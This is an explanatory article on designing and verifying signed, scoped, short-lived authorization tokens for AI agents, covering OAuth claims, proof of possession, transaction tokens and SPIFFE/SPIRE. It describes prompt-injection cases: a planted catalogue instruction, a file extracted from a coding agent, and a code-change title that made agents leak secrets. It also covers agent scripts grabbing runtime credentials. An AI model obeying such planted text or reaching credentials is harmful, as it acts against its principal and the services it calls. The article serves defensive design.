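# Scoped, time-limited attestations of what an AI agent may do, and how services verify them

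## Why a service needs more than the agent's word

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose and carry out actions by calling other software, such as sending an email, changing a file, or placing an order. The service where each action takes place has to decide whether to carry it out. An authorization attestation gives the service evidence for that decision. It is a statement, signed by someone other than the agent, of what a particular agent may do, at which service, and until when.

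### One request, from instruction to reply

An office manager might tell an agent to order printer toner from the firm's usual supplier today, for no more than €200. The manager is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The runtime is the software and machines that start the agent, carry its requests over the network and can hold keys without exposing them to the model.

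*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop an AI agent runs. The agent sends the model all the relevant information it has, including the manager's instruction, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model chooses a next step, such as searching the supplier's catalogue. The agent runs the search, adds the result to the model's context and repeats the process until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. In one round, the model chooses "place order", and the agent sends a request to the supplier.

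The supplier's ordering system is the service. So far it has received only a message supposedly from the manager's agent, which anyone could have sent. So before sending the order, the runtime obtains an attestation from an issuer, the party whose key signs it. The issuer can be the runtime itself or an authorization server behind it, which asks the manager to log in and approve the purchase. The runtime attaches the attestation to the request. The service checks the signature and checks that the attestation is meant for this supplier, is still valid, and allows €140 of toner. It then accepts or refuses the order and replies to the agent.

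### Why the agent cannot vouch for itself

A service can't rely on the agent's word alone, because text from strangers can change what the agent reports. The agent has the manager's instruction in its context and will usually report it correctly, but the same context holds the catalogue it has just read. A product page can contain a sentence telling any agent that reads it to order ten cartons and ship them to another address. The model receives both as text, and nothing in the text reliably distinguishes an order from its principal from one planted by someone else. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, and it has already led agents to publish the contents of private code repositories. An agent misled in this way would tell the supplier that the manager wants ten cartons, as fluently as it would report a real instruction.

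Ganesan (2026) adds that agents act at machine speed with no human checking each step, and that they start other programs whose behaviour the agents' own safeguards do not observe. Ganesan makes these points in *Agent Authenticator*, a design for agent credentials that nobody has yet fully built.

Some models spot planted instructions some of the time, and better models may do so more often. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an exchange about this kind of detection between the security firm Ox Security and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Ox had got a sensitive file out of Anthropic's coding agent after the user permanently approved access to a harmless one. According to Ox, Anthropic's position was that the model's detection of malicious content is "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary". If the developer does not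 want to rely on it, a supplier has even less reason to, because the supplier cannot see which model is running or what it has read.

Giving the agent a signing key does not help if the model can access the key, because anyone who steers the model can then control what gets signed. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require that the language model have no access to any credentials, whether the agent's own or those for the tools it calls. They use "agent" for the whole program around the model. The part that holds the credentials belongs to the runtime, as defined above.

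### Signatures, hashes and tokens

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different output, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore stand in for a long document or a key.

In a digital signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key *sk* and publishes the matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes its hash *H(m)* and then the signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*). Anyone who has *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly this message. The verifier needs no secret, which is a large advantage over passwords. Verification shows where a message came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it is true.

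The usual container for signed statements on the web is the JSON Web Token (JWT). It consists of a header that specifies the signing algorithm, a payload, and a signature over both. The payload is a list of named fields called claims. In a token for an agent, `client_id` identifies the agent, `sub` identifies the person it acts for, and `aud` (for "audience") identifies the service that should accept the token. The `scope` claim lists what the token permits, and `exp` gives the time it expires. An ordinary JWT is signed but not encrypted, so anyone who obtains one can read it.

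Someone who obtains a token can use it if it is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. The crudest bearer credential is the API key, a fixed string that a service gives a customer, typically with broad powers and a long life. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objects that neither API keys nor bearer tokens prove identity, because any person or program that obtains one can present it. They do leak, through configuration files and logs.

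A key-bound token is useless to someone who copies it out of a log, because using it also requires a private key that only the runtime holds. The issuer puts the hash of the matching public key in the token. With every request, the runtime signs a short fresh message containing details such as the service's address and the time, and the service verifies this second signature against the key identified in the token. NIST recommends one such scheme, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), against many forms of token theft. It does not protect against an agent that follows a planted instruction, because the right runtime is still using the right key.

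### Delegation, and the roles in OAuth

Authentication establishes who is sending a request but not what that sender may do, which is a matter of authorization. The supplier can be certain that it is dealing with the firm's agent and still have no reason to believe that the agent is allowed to buy a €5,000 printer.

According to NIST, people already commonly give agents their own passwords. If an office manager does this, a supplier cannot tell the agent's orders from the manager's. The supplier's records attribute every action to the manager, and the agent can do whatever the manager can.

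OAuth exists to avoid this. It is a framework of protocols for delegating limited access without handing over a password. The example in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the charter of the group that maintains OAuth, is a user who lets a printing website fetch private pictures from a photo-sharing site without giving it control of the whole account. (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.) OAuth has its own names for the parties:

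| Party | In the toner order | Name in OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The office manager | Resource owner |
| Agent | The program that lets the model act | Client |
| Runtime | The software that starts the agent and holds its keys | Part of the client |
| Issuer | The server where the manager approves the purchase | Authorization server |
| Service | The supplier's ordering system | Resource server |

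In the standard flow, the client sends the manager's browser to the authorization server. The manager logs in and approves the access there, so the agent never sees the manager's password. The server then returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges, along with proof of its own identity, for an access token. The client presents this token to the resource server. A JWT access token with an audience, an expiry time and a narrow enough scope is effectively an authorization attestation.

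The runtime is the weak row in the table. Whether the same program makes the decisions and holds the keys matters a great deal for an agent, but hardly at all for an ordinary client, which does what its developer wrote. Ganesan objects that OAuth doesn't specify where the client's keys are kept.

The word "attestation" also has an older use in computer security that is easy to confuse with this one. Remote attestation is signed evidence about which software and hardware a machine is running. It grants no permission, so a machine can prove that it runs exactly the approved software and still not be allowed to make a purchase. An authorization attestation can be valid even when the machine presenting it runs something quite different from what its owner thinks. An issuer may therefore ask for remote attestation before it signs a permission.

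### What agents use today

The best numbers are on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, often to provide access to another service such as a code host or a database.

In October 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) used a language model to analyze the README files of 5,205 open-source repositories, the descriptions developers write for users. By this count, 88% of the servers required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

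These figures are less certain than they look. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to hold real servers. The 88% headline figure combines the 53% of servers with static credentials, the 8.5% with OAuth, and the 26.4% whose credential type the language model could not identify. The study established very little about that last group, and Skverer concedes that the model probably misjudged some of it. Without that group, static credentials are still far more common, at about 86% of the remainder, compared with 14% for OAuth.

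Skverer counted the credentials that servers use to reach the systems behind them, while newer studies count what servers require from their callers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, of which 40.55% required no credentials, 29% required a static token or key and 30.45% required OAuth. The most recent count, in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), uses a directory's checks of 8,774 hosted servers as of 30 November 2026. Of these, 53% gave a full list of their tools to a caller without credentials, 34% enforced OAuth and 6% used API keys. Some of the 53% may still require credentials to use the tools. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which used a much smaller sample of 414 servers from July 2026, found no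 OAuth on 91.8% of them.

The 8.5% figure from 2025 and the 34% figure from 2026 measure different things, so the increase can't be read as progress. The newer studies also disagree with each other, partly because each found its servers in a different way. Not every open server is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues sampled the unauthenticated ones and judged most of them to be tests or demonstrations, though one gave any caller more than 5,000 customer records.

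Using OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth-based servers they could test from end to end.

Static keys persist partly for reasons outside MCP. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth, so the tool has to ask for an API key. MCP's own authentication rules have also changed. The first version had no mandatory authentication, the March 2025 revision added OAuth, and the June 2025 revision required servers to check that a token was meant for them. Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up. Static keys also leak. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

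### Where the standards stand

As of late 2026, there is no finished standard for authorizing agents. The nearest thing to a common outline is a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, whose six authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It is known as AIMS, after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes. The draft treats an agent like any other running software that needs an identity, and shows how to combine OAuth with existing identity systems rather than introducing a new protocol. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a successor under the group's name had replaced it. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text. It is still an Internet-Draft, which its authors can change at any time and which the IETF asks people to cite only as work in progress.

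According to the notes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a meeting on 3 June, Pieter Kasselman defended the approach by complaining that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols when AI is software and nobody is starting from scratch. But in the OAuth group's discussion two days earlier, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Dick Hardt said that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 specification and now promotes a separate protocol. George Fletcher had used a language model to find the relevant drafts and counted 32 from the previous six months, more than he could read. Bjorn Hjelm objected that he saw a pile of solutions but no agreement on the problem, and that people were using different words for the same things.

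On 4 June 2026 the IETF approved a new charter for the OAuth group that adds the authorization of automated agents to its work, including agents that act across several organisations. The charter sets December 2026 as the target for submitting OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the framework, for approval. MCP already builds on OAuth 2.1, so it depends on a draft that is not yet approved.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to build and document working examples with commercial products. The project would at first cover only agents inside an enterprise. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, which are roughly what the supplier faces in the toner order. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed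 on 27 October.

### Trust moves to the issuer

Suppose the supplier receives an order with a key-bound token, both signatures verify, and the audience, expiry time and spending limit are in order. The supplier then knows that someone with the issuer's key signed this permission, and that someone with the private key matching the token sent the request. To conclude that the office manager allowed this purchase, the supplier must also believe several things about the issuer that it can't check from the token. The issuer must have kept its key to itself, recognised the manager and not an impostor, described the purchase accurately when it asked for approval, and signed nothing wider than what the manager approved.

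With verification, the supplier therefore trusts the issuer instead of the agent. This is well worth doing because an issuer does one narrow job with ordinary code and has no need to read catalogue pages, whereas trusting an agent means trusting everything it has read. The supplier can also decide in advance which issuers to accept. But the security arguments depend on the issuer being sound, which they do not prove. Zhou and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the authorization server, and Ganesan puts a compromised identity provider out of scope. If an issuer signs whatever the agent asks for, the supplier is again relying on the agent's word, even though the signature is valid.

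## Writing the permission: who may do what, and where

How much a service can rely on an attestation depends on what the issuer wrote in it. If an issuer signs only "this agent may make refunds", an agent that follows a planted instruction can refund every order in the shop with a valid permission.

### A complete attestation

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent. A customer complains about order 4711, and a supervisor in the support team allows the agent to refund up to €100 on it. An outside company, the payments service, handles the shop's money. At 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, the shop's authorization server issues an attestation that is good for five minutes. Decoded, it looks like this:

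```
{
  "typ": "at+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "kid": "shop-key-7"
}
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "sub": "u-5f29c1",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "jti": "3d1f6a52-8c07-4e9b-a1d4-5b0e72c9f318",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "pT9wL3kXvB0qHn7RzYcE5mUa2sGd8fJo6iQxWt1NhKs" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://payments.example/types/refund",
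      "locations": ["https://payments.example/refunds"],
      "actions": ["refund"],
      "identifier": "order-4711",
      "maxTotal": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "100.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first block is the header. `alg` gives the signature algorithm, and `kid` identifies the issuer's signing key, so services can still find the right key when the issuer replaces its keys. `typ` marks the token as an access token. Without it, the payments service could accept another JWT from the same issuer, such as a proof of login, as a permission. *JWT BCP* (Sheffer, 2026), a draft update of the IETF's security advice on JWTs, calls this cross-JWT confusion.

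The second block is the payload. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines the claims `iss`, `sub`, `aud`, `iat`, `exp` and `jti`, and makes them all optional. A token can therefore follow the standard and still lack the claim that would have stopped a bad refund, so the shop and the payments service have to agree in advance which claims are required.

### What goes wrong without each claim

**Issuer (`iss`).** The payments service works for many shops, each with its own authorization server, and `iss` identifies which server's keys to use. If the service tried every key it trusted, another shop's server could sign a refund on this shop's order. Sheffer requires the service to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token, because anyone can put any name in the claim.

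**Subject (`sub`) and acting agent (`client_id`).** `sub` identifies the supervisor, here by a code, and `client_id` identifies the agent. Kasselman and colleagues require services to use both when deciding on a request. Without `sub`, the payments service cannot apply the supervisor's limits, such as a daily total, and its records do not show on whose authority the agent sent the money. Without `client_id`, the service cannot tell the agent from the supervisor, so it cannot block a misbehaving agent without also blocking the supervisor.

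Drafts differ in how they fill these claims. The example token in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) puts the agent in `sub` and the person who created the task in a separate field. A service that expects `sub` to hold the user would mistake the agent for a human.

`client_id` is also ambiguous. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the shop runs fifty copies of its support agent under one `client_id`, the claim does not show which copy asked for the refund.

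**Audience (`aud`).** If a token has no audience, every service that trusts the issuer may accept it. Sheffer describes a substitution attack in which a service legitimately receives a token and then presents it to another service. Key binding blocks this attack because the dishonest service lacks the private key, but it does not stop a misled agent from presenting the token to a second payments company itself.

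*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026), a proposal for naming agents and certifying their abilities, makes the audience optional and recommends omitting it for low-risk work so that more services can accept the same token. Sheffer requires an audience whenever one issuer serves more than one recipient. They agree on refunds, because Rodriguez also wants an audience for financial approvals.

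The issue time (`iat`) and expiry time (`exp`) are both given in seconds since the start of 1970, and they are 300 seconds apart. Without `exp`, the permission lasts until somebody withdraws it. If `iat` is missing, the service can't tell how old a token is, so it can't refuse tokens issued before a known break-in. Jones lets services allow for badly set clocks, usually by no more than a few minutes, but a three-minute allowance extends a five-minute permission to eight minutes.

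Each attestation gets a **unique identifier (`jti`)** that the issuer never reuses. Without it, the payments service cannot easily tell a second refund under the same permission from a refund under a new one.

"Up to €100" could limit each refund or the total. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), another draft format for agent permissions, defines its spending cap as the maximum for any single transaction. Under that definition, an agent could refund €80 twice within the five minutes without exceeding the cap. The example therefore calls the field `maxTotal`, which the payments service defines as the limit on the sum of all refunds under one attestation. To enforce it, the service has to keep a running total for each `jti`. AAE also offers a flag for single-use permissions and requires a service to share its record of used ones among all its machines. Otherwise, a copy would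 work on a machine with no record that the original had been used.

**Key (`cnf`).** The value under `jkt` is the hash of the runtime's public key. Without `cnf`, the attestation would be a bearer token, and anyone who stole it could use it for up to five minutes.

**Scope (`authorization_details`).** The last claim contains the permission. Without it, the payments service could identify the requester but would have to apply the general permissions it gives the shop's software. The claim's `type` field determines how the service interprets the other fields. `locations` gives the address where the permission applies, `actions` gives the operation, and `identifier` gives the order.

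### Four ways to write the limit

The example uses one of several ways to express scope. Others would write the same permission differently, and some cannot write it at all.

| Form | How it would write the refund permission | Does it hold the agent to €100? |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope string | `refunds:write` | No, it covers every order and every amount |
| Authorization details | An object with the order and a maximum | Yes, if the payments service has defined a field for the maximum |
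| Policy rule | `input.order == "4711"` and `input.amount <= 100` | Yes, if the payments service can run the rule |
| Transaction token | `"order": "4711", "amount": "80.00"` | No, it fixes the amount of one refund already under way |

**Scope strings.** A scope string is a label such as `refunds:write`, whose meaning the service decides. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* says such labels are good enough for read access to a profile but not for a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Cruz gives the example of `write:cms`, which lets an agent write to a website's content system but cannot distinguish saving a draft from publishing it. A shop could invent the label `refund:4711:eur100`, but this would be an undocumented structured format that both servers would need private code to parse.

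**Authorization details.** RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, replaces the label with a list of objects. Each object has a `type`, which determines the other fields it may contain. The standard defines some common fields, including `actions`, `locations`, `datatypes` and `identifier`, and each service's designers add their own, such as `maxTotal` above.

An object grants every combination of the values it lists. For example, an object with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" lets an agent read and write both types. An issuer who wants an agent to read contacts and write photos, but not to write contacts, has to use two objects. Combining them into one is an easy mistake, and it always grants too much access.

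Because every service defines its own types, there is no general way to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. "Write" includes "read" in some systems but not in others. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the comparison to the definition of each type, which makes it harder to pass on part of a permission. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard also provides no machine-readable description of the types, so an agent's developer has to learn them some other way. If the shop changes payments company, someone will have to rewrite the refund permission.

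How a service handles a field it doesn't recognise can matter more than the format. Jones tells software to ignore claims it doesn't understand, unless the application has a stricter rule. If the shop put a home-made claim `max_refund` next to the broad scope `refunds:write`, a payments service that didn't recognise the claim would skip it and refund any amount. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the authorization server to reject a request with an unknown type or field, which catches errors before anything is signed, but each deployment decides how the service then processes the details. The transaction rules in Kroehl's format require the service to treat a constraint of unknown type as failed, which is clearly the better default for anything that moves money.

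**Policy rules.** Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, express the permission as a small program. The agent proposes a rule in Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine, and sends it to the authorization server. If the user approves, the server registers the rule and issues a token that contains only the rule's identifier. The service looks the rule up and runs it on each request. For the refund, the rule would read:

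```
package agent
allow {
  input.action == "refund"
  input.order == "4711"
  input.currency == "EUR"
  input.amount <= 100
}
```

All four conditions must hold. A rule of this kind can express almost anything, such as different limits for different customers. But the service has to get the rule from the authorization server and give it the right inputs. The token alone also no longer shows what the limit was, so it proves little in a later dispute unless somebody has kept the rule.

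Kroehl objects to putting programs in permissions because two services should always reach the same verdict on the same request. Kroehl instead allows only three tests: a value equals a given string, a value is on a list, or a whole number lies within a range. The €100 limit becomes a range up to 10,000 cents, because Kroehl excludes decimal fractions. These tests use no clock and no stored counters, so they can't limit the total of several refunds. They are enough for a single refund, and a reviewer can check them at a glance, unlike a long Rego program.

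Structured formats can be ambiguous too. In Cruz's draft, a request may go ahead if any listed permission grants it, but the service is also supposed to use the first one that matches. Suppose a token lists refunds up to €20 and then refunds up to €100. An €80 refund passes under the "any" rule but fails under the "first match" rule, so two services following the same text could disagree.

### Transaction tokens

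A transaction token serves a different purpose. When the payments service accepts a refund, several of its internal programs have to act. One updates the accounts, and another instructs the bank. If they pass along the agent's attestation, each of them holds a permission for up to €100. Passing along an ordinary access token is more dangerous because it often covers many transactions. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds such a token in a log or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction with a larger amount.

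Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, avoid this by exchanging the token at the entrance. In the refund example, it would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the attestation with a request to refund €80.
2. The entry point of the payments service checks the request against the €100 limit.
3. The entry point sends the attestation and the details of the request to an internal token service.
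4. The token service returns a new signed token. Its `tctx` claim, for "transaction context", contains the action, the order and the amount of €80.
5. The entry point passes this token to the first internal program, and each program passes it on unchanged to the next.

An attacker who controls an internal program cannot change the amount in a token from €80 to €8,000, because the change would invalidate the signature. The attacker could still present the same token twice. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens do not resist replay. They rely on lifetimes of minutes or less and on a transaction identifier that programs can record and reject if it appears again.

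These tokens work only inside one trust domain, a group of systems under common security rules, and the draft forbids their use as access tokens, so they can't replace the attestation. The attestation sets the limit at the boundary between the shop and the payments service, and the transaction token fixes the amount once the request has crossed it. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the idea to several agents working in turn. The token service replaces the token at each handover, updating the part about the agent but keeping the subject and the original acting party.

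### From a task to a list of permissions

To write a permission in any of these formats, somebody must already know what the agent needs. The supervisor probably typed "sort out the complaint about order 4711", and a program turned this into JSON permitting a refund of at most €100 at one payments service.

Kasselman and colleagues call the task a mission. They expect a planning step to translate it into specific permissions before the agent asks for authorization, but their draft leaves the method out of scope. They recommend that agents request only the minimum they need, but that minimum depends on facts the agent may not have yet. The agent learns whether order 4711 calls for a refund, a replacement or an apology only when it reads the complaint, and by then the model's context contains text written by a stranger.

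If the list of permissions is too short, the agent stops halfway and asks for more, and a supervisor who gets ten such requests an hour will soon approve them unread. Unneeded permissions are also a risk, because an attacker who plants instructions for the agent can exploit them.

Liu and colleagues give an example of the translation. A user tells an agent, "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The authorization server then asks the user to approve a more definite permission, which lets the agent put "items under $50" in the cart until 23:59 as part of that day's promotion. This version allows several items instead of one, replaces "cheap" with a number, and replaces "night" with a promotion that the user never mentioned.

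The rule in the same example differs again, allowing any transaction with an amount of at most 50. That includes an item at exactly $50, which the approved text excludes. The rule also mentions neither a currency nor a shopping cart, so it would allow a purchase too. Liu and colleagues no doubt simplified it for print, but nothing in their design guarantees that the rule the service enforces means the same as the sentence the user approves.

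In this design, the language model is untrusted. The authorization server displays the proposed operation on a screen it controls and puts a signed copy of the displayed text into the token. That record helps establish afterwards whether the user, the model or the screen was at fault. The safeguard prevents a bad translation only if the user reads the text carefully and the rule matches it.

A shop can also leave the model less to translate by writing the permission "refund on one order, up to €100" once, having a person review it, and letting the model supply only the order number. Liu and colleagues allow for something similar when they suggest listing the operations that an agent may ever receive. Another option is to leave blanks for a person to fill in. In a medical example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, an application asks to read a patient's record without knowing the record number.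 The user picks the record on the authorization server's screen, and the server adds the number to the permission. For the refund, the supervisor could enter the maximum there, without involving the model. Both options work best for routine tasks, because an agent with an open-ended job would need too many templates.

None of these drafts reports how often a model gets the translation right. Rodriguez measured an easier part of the problem, whether a naming scheme can cover everything agents do. The scheme describes abilities as paths such as `/workflow/approval/invoice`. It gave a distinct name to each of the 369 tools that Rodriguez collected from five agent frameworks, so a permission can refer to any of them unambiguously. This result doesn't show whether a model would pick the right tools for a complaint about order 4711. A useful test would have to count separately the permissions a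 task needs but the list lacks and the permissions on the list that the task does not need.

### What to leave out

The more detail an attestation contains, the more the service learns about people. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs the route and dates, but if the attestation also includes the purpose, the airline learns about the medical condition and the secret interview too. Services that compare identifiers can also combine their information and learn more about a person than any of them could alone.

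Some of the drafts call for details that could identify people. Kroehl recommends a readable statement of purpose for the audit log. The example token by Liu and colleagues contains the text the user approved and a device fingerprint, a code that may stay the same wherever that device is used. Cruz gives the most practical advice, which is to state the purpose as a category such as "research" rather than a sentence about Alice's doctoral thesis, use random codes for people and tasks, and change the tracing code with each task. The refund attestation therefore omits the supervisor's name, the customer's name and the complaint, since the payments service can decide without them.

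**Per-service identifiers.** The code `u-5f29c1` can stand for the supervisor at this payments service only, while a parcel company sees a different code. Cruz proposes per-service codes for agents too, with the authorization server keeping the table that connects them. The runtime also needs a different key for each service. If it uses one key everywhere, the hash in `cnf` is identical in every attestation, and two services can match it even if the issuer varies the codes.

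The drawback is that a fraud investigator can no longer match the records of two companies without the issuer's help. Kasselman and colleagues instead want each agent to have exactly one identifier, and they rely on stable identifiers so that auditors can trace who did what across services. The two aims are compatible only if the issuer keeps its table safe and opens it when there is good reason. An issuer that loses the table, or has something to hide, can leave auditors unable to trace an agent's actions across services.

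With **selective disclosure**, the issuer signs hashes of the claims instead of the claims themselves. For each claim, it picks a random number *r*, called a salt, and signs *H*(*r*, name, value). The runtime holds all the salts and values, and gives each service only the ones it needs. The service recomputes those hashes and compares them with the signed ones. Without the salt, a service could work out an undisclosed employee's name by hashing the names of all the shop's employees and seeing which one matched.

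This method is useful when several services have to see the same signed statement. But the signature and hashes are the same each time, so services can still link two presentations of the statement unless the issuer supplies a fresh copy for each. An attestation with a single audience rarely needs the method, because the issuer can omit details that audience doesn't need. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this filtering. With either method, a service that later has to justify a payment can produce only the claims it saw.

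**Opaque tokens.** An opaque token is a random string with no readable content. The service sends it to the authorization server to check whether it is valid and what it permits, a process called introspection in OAuth. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this approach when tokens should reveal as little as possible, because anyone who intercepts the string can't read anything from it, and the server can tailor its answer to each service.

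However, the authorization server now learns when and where the agent uses each permission. If the server is unreachable, the payments service cannot check the refund. The service also has weaker evidence for an auditor, because a signed attestation on file would show exactly what the shop permitted on 5 December, while an opaque token leaves it with only its own note of the server's reply, unless the server signs its replies.

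## Issuing the attestation out of the agent's reach

The payments service can rely on the refund attestation only if the support agent could not have signed it. An agent that can reach the issuer's key can grant itself any permission. Even without the key, if the agent can read a finished bearer token, it can be tricked by a planted instruction into sending the token anywhere. Issuing an attestation safely therefore depends mostly on which program holds which secret.

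### What must stay out of reach

The rule that the language model must not have access to credentials is too narrow if taken literally. Many agents start other programs, such as scripts and installers, that can read files the model never sees. Ganesan therefore treats the model-driven process and everything it starts as untrusted.

Two of the incidents that Ganesan reviews show why attestations should be issued out of the agent's reach. In 2025, malicious versions of the software-building tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already installed there to help search for them. The credentials were in files that any local program could read. Better instructions to the model would not have helped, because ordinary malware collected the credentials. In 2026, a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which leaked secrets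 from their own environment.

The agent must not have access to the issuer's signing key, the runtime's private key, or any token that works without the runtime's key. Hiding the keys is not enough if the agent can get any message signed. A key inside a security chip can't leave the chip, but a program with permission to use the chip can use it to sign any message. The program that holds the key therefore has to check each request against what the agent is permitted to do before signing it.

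For the refund, the model outputs only a proposed action, "refund €80 on order 4711". The runtime, which runs under a different user account or on a different machine, builds, signs and sends the request. The runtime also has to remove tokens from error messages and logs before the model reads them, since an error that includes the failed request can reveal the token.

### How a runtime gets its first credential

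Before the authorization server issues anything to the runtime, it must identify the program making the request. Using a password stored on the machine would recreate the problem of secrets kept in files. SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs and proving those names, avoids the stored password by relying on information about the program from the cloud provider and the operating system. SPIRE is software that implements the standard.

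SPIRE consists of a central server, which holds the signing key, and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it contains no language model. An administrator first registers a name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/support-runtime`, and the conditions a program must meet to receive it. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives an example whose conditions specify the group of cloud machines, the section of the cluster, the account the program runs under, and the exact software image.

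SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program then gets its credential:

1. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it presents an identity document from Amazon, and the SPIRE server checks the document with Amazon.
2. The server gives the helper a credential of its own and the registrations that apply to this machine.
3. The helper creates key pairs for the registered programs and sends the server the public keys. The server signs a certificate for each, linking the public key to the SPIFFE name.
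4. The runtime starts and asks the helper for its credential over a local connection, without a password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up details such as its user account, file path and container.
6. If these details match a registration, the helper hands over the certificate and the private key.

The private key never crosses the network. According to Vega, the certificate lasts one hour by default, and the helper supplies a new key and certificate before the current certificate expires.

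The issuer can check more than the program's identity at this point. Kasselman and colleagues list the software's origin, measurements of whether anyone has altered it, and evidence from trusted hardware. The results can determine whether the program gets a credential and how long it lasts. The checks can run again at every renewal, so a machine that no longer passes loses access when its current credential expires. But they examine only software and machines, so an agent following a planted instruction passes all of them.

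SPIRE doesn't by itself separate the model from the key, because it gives the key to the program in step 6. If that program is the whole agent, every tool that runs inside it may be able to read the key. The conditions can also be too loose. If the administrator registers only a user account and a container, a script that the model starts in that container under the same account meets both conditions. The script can then request the same credential, and SPIRE will supply it as designed.

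The remedy is to give the runtime its own account and container and register only those. Vega describes a suitable arrangement, in which a proxy next to the program holds the certificate and makes connections for it. The proxy must restrict what the agent can send, or the agent can do through the proxy everything it could have done with the key.

SPIRE issues an identity. Vega puts authorization outside the project's scope, so the certificate proves that the shop's support runtime is calling but does not authorize it to make refunds. The runtime presents the certificate to the shop's authorization server in place of a stored client password and requests the refund permission. If the supervisor has approved the request, the server issues the five-minute attestation with the hash of a public key in `cnf`.

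### Proof of possession, step by step

That hash makes the attestation a key-bound token. Let *T* be the attestation and (*sk*, *pk*) the runtime's key pair. In the application-level schemes, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. When the runtime asks for *T*, it sends *pk* and signs a message with *sk*, which shows the issuer that it holds the key.
2. The issuer writes *H*(*pk*) into `cnf` and signs *T*.
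3. For each request to the service, the runtime writes a short proof *p* with details of the request, the time, a random identifier and *H*(*T*). It computes *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*p*)).
4. The runtime sends *T*, *pk*, *p* and *σ* with the request.
5. The service verifies the issuer's signature on *T*, checks that *H*(*pk*) equals the value in `cnf`, and runs Verify(*pk*, *p*, *σ*).
6. The service compares *p* with the request it received, and refuses it if the details differ, the proof is too old or the identifier has appeared before.

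A thief who has only *T* fails at step 5. Including *H*(*T*) prevents anyone from using the proof with a different token for the same key. The four common schemes differ mainly in how much of the request the signature covers, which determines what a thief who copies both *T* and the proof can do.

| Scheme | What the runtime's signature covers | What a thief can do with a copied token and proof | Behind a proxy that decrypts traffic |
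|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | One encrypted connection | Nothing, since the proof fails on any other connection | The service can't see the certificate unless the proxy forwards it |
| DPoP | Method, address and token | Send other content to the same address while the proof is still good | The check fails if the service doesn't know its public address |
| WIMSE proof token | Recipient and tokens | Send other content to the same recipient while the proof is still good | The check works, but the proxy can alter the content |
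| HTTP message signature | Method, path, query, content, recipient and identity token | Repeat the identical request while the signature is still good | The check works if the proxy leaves the signed parts alone |

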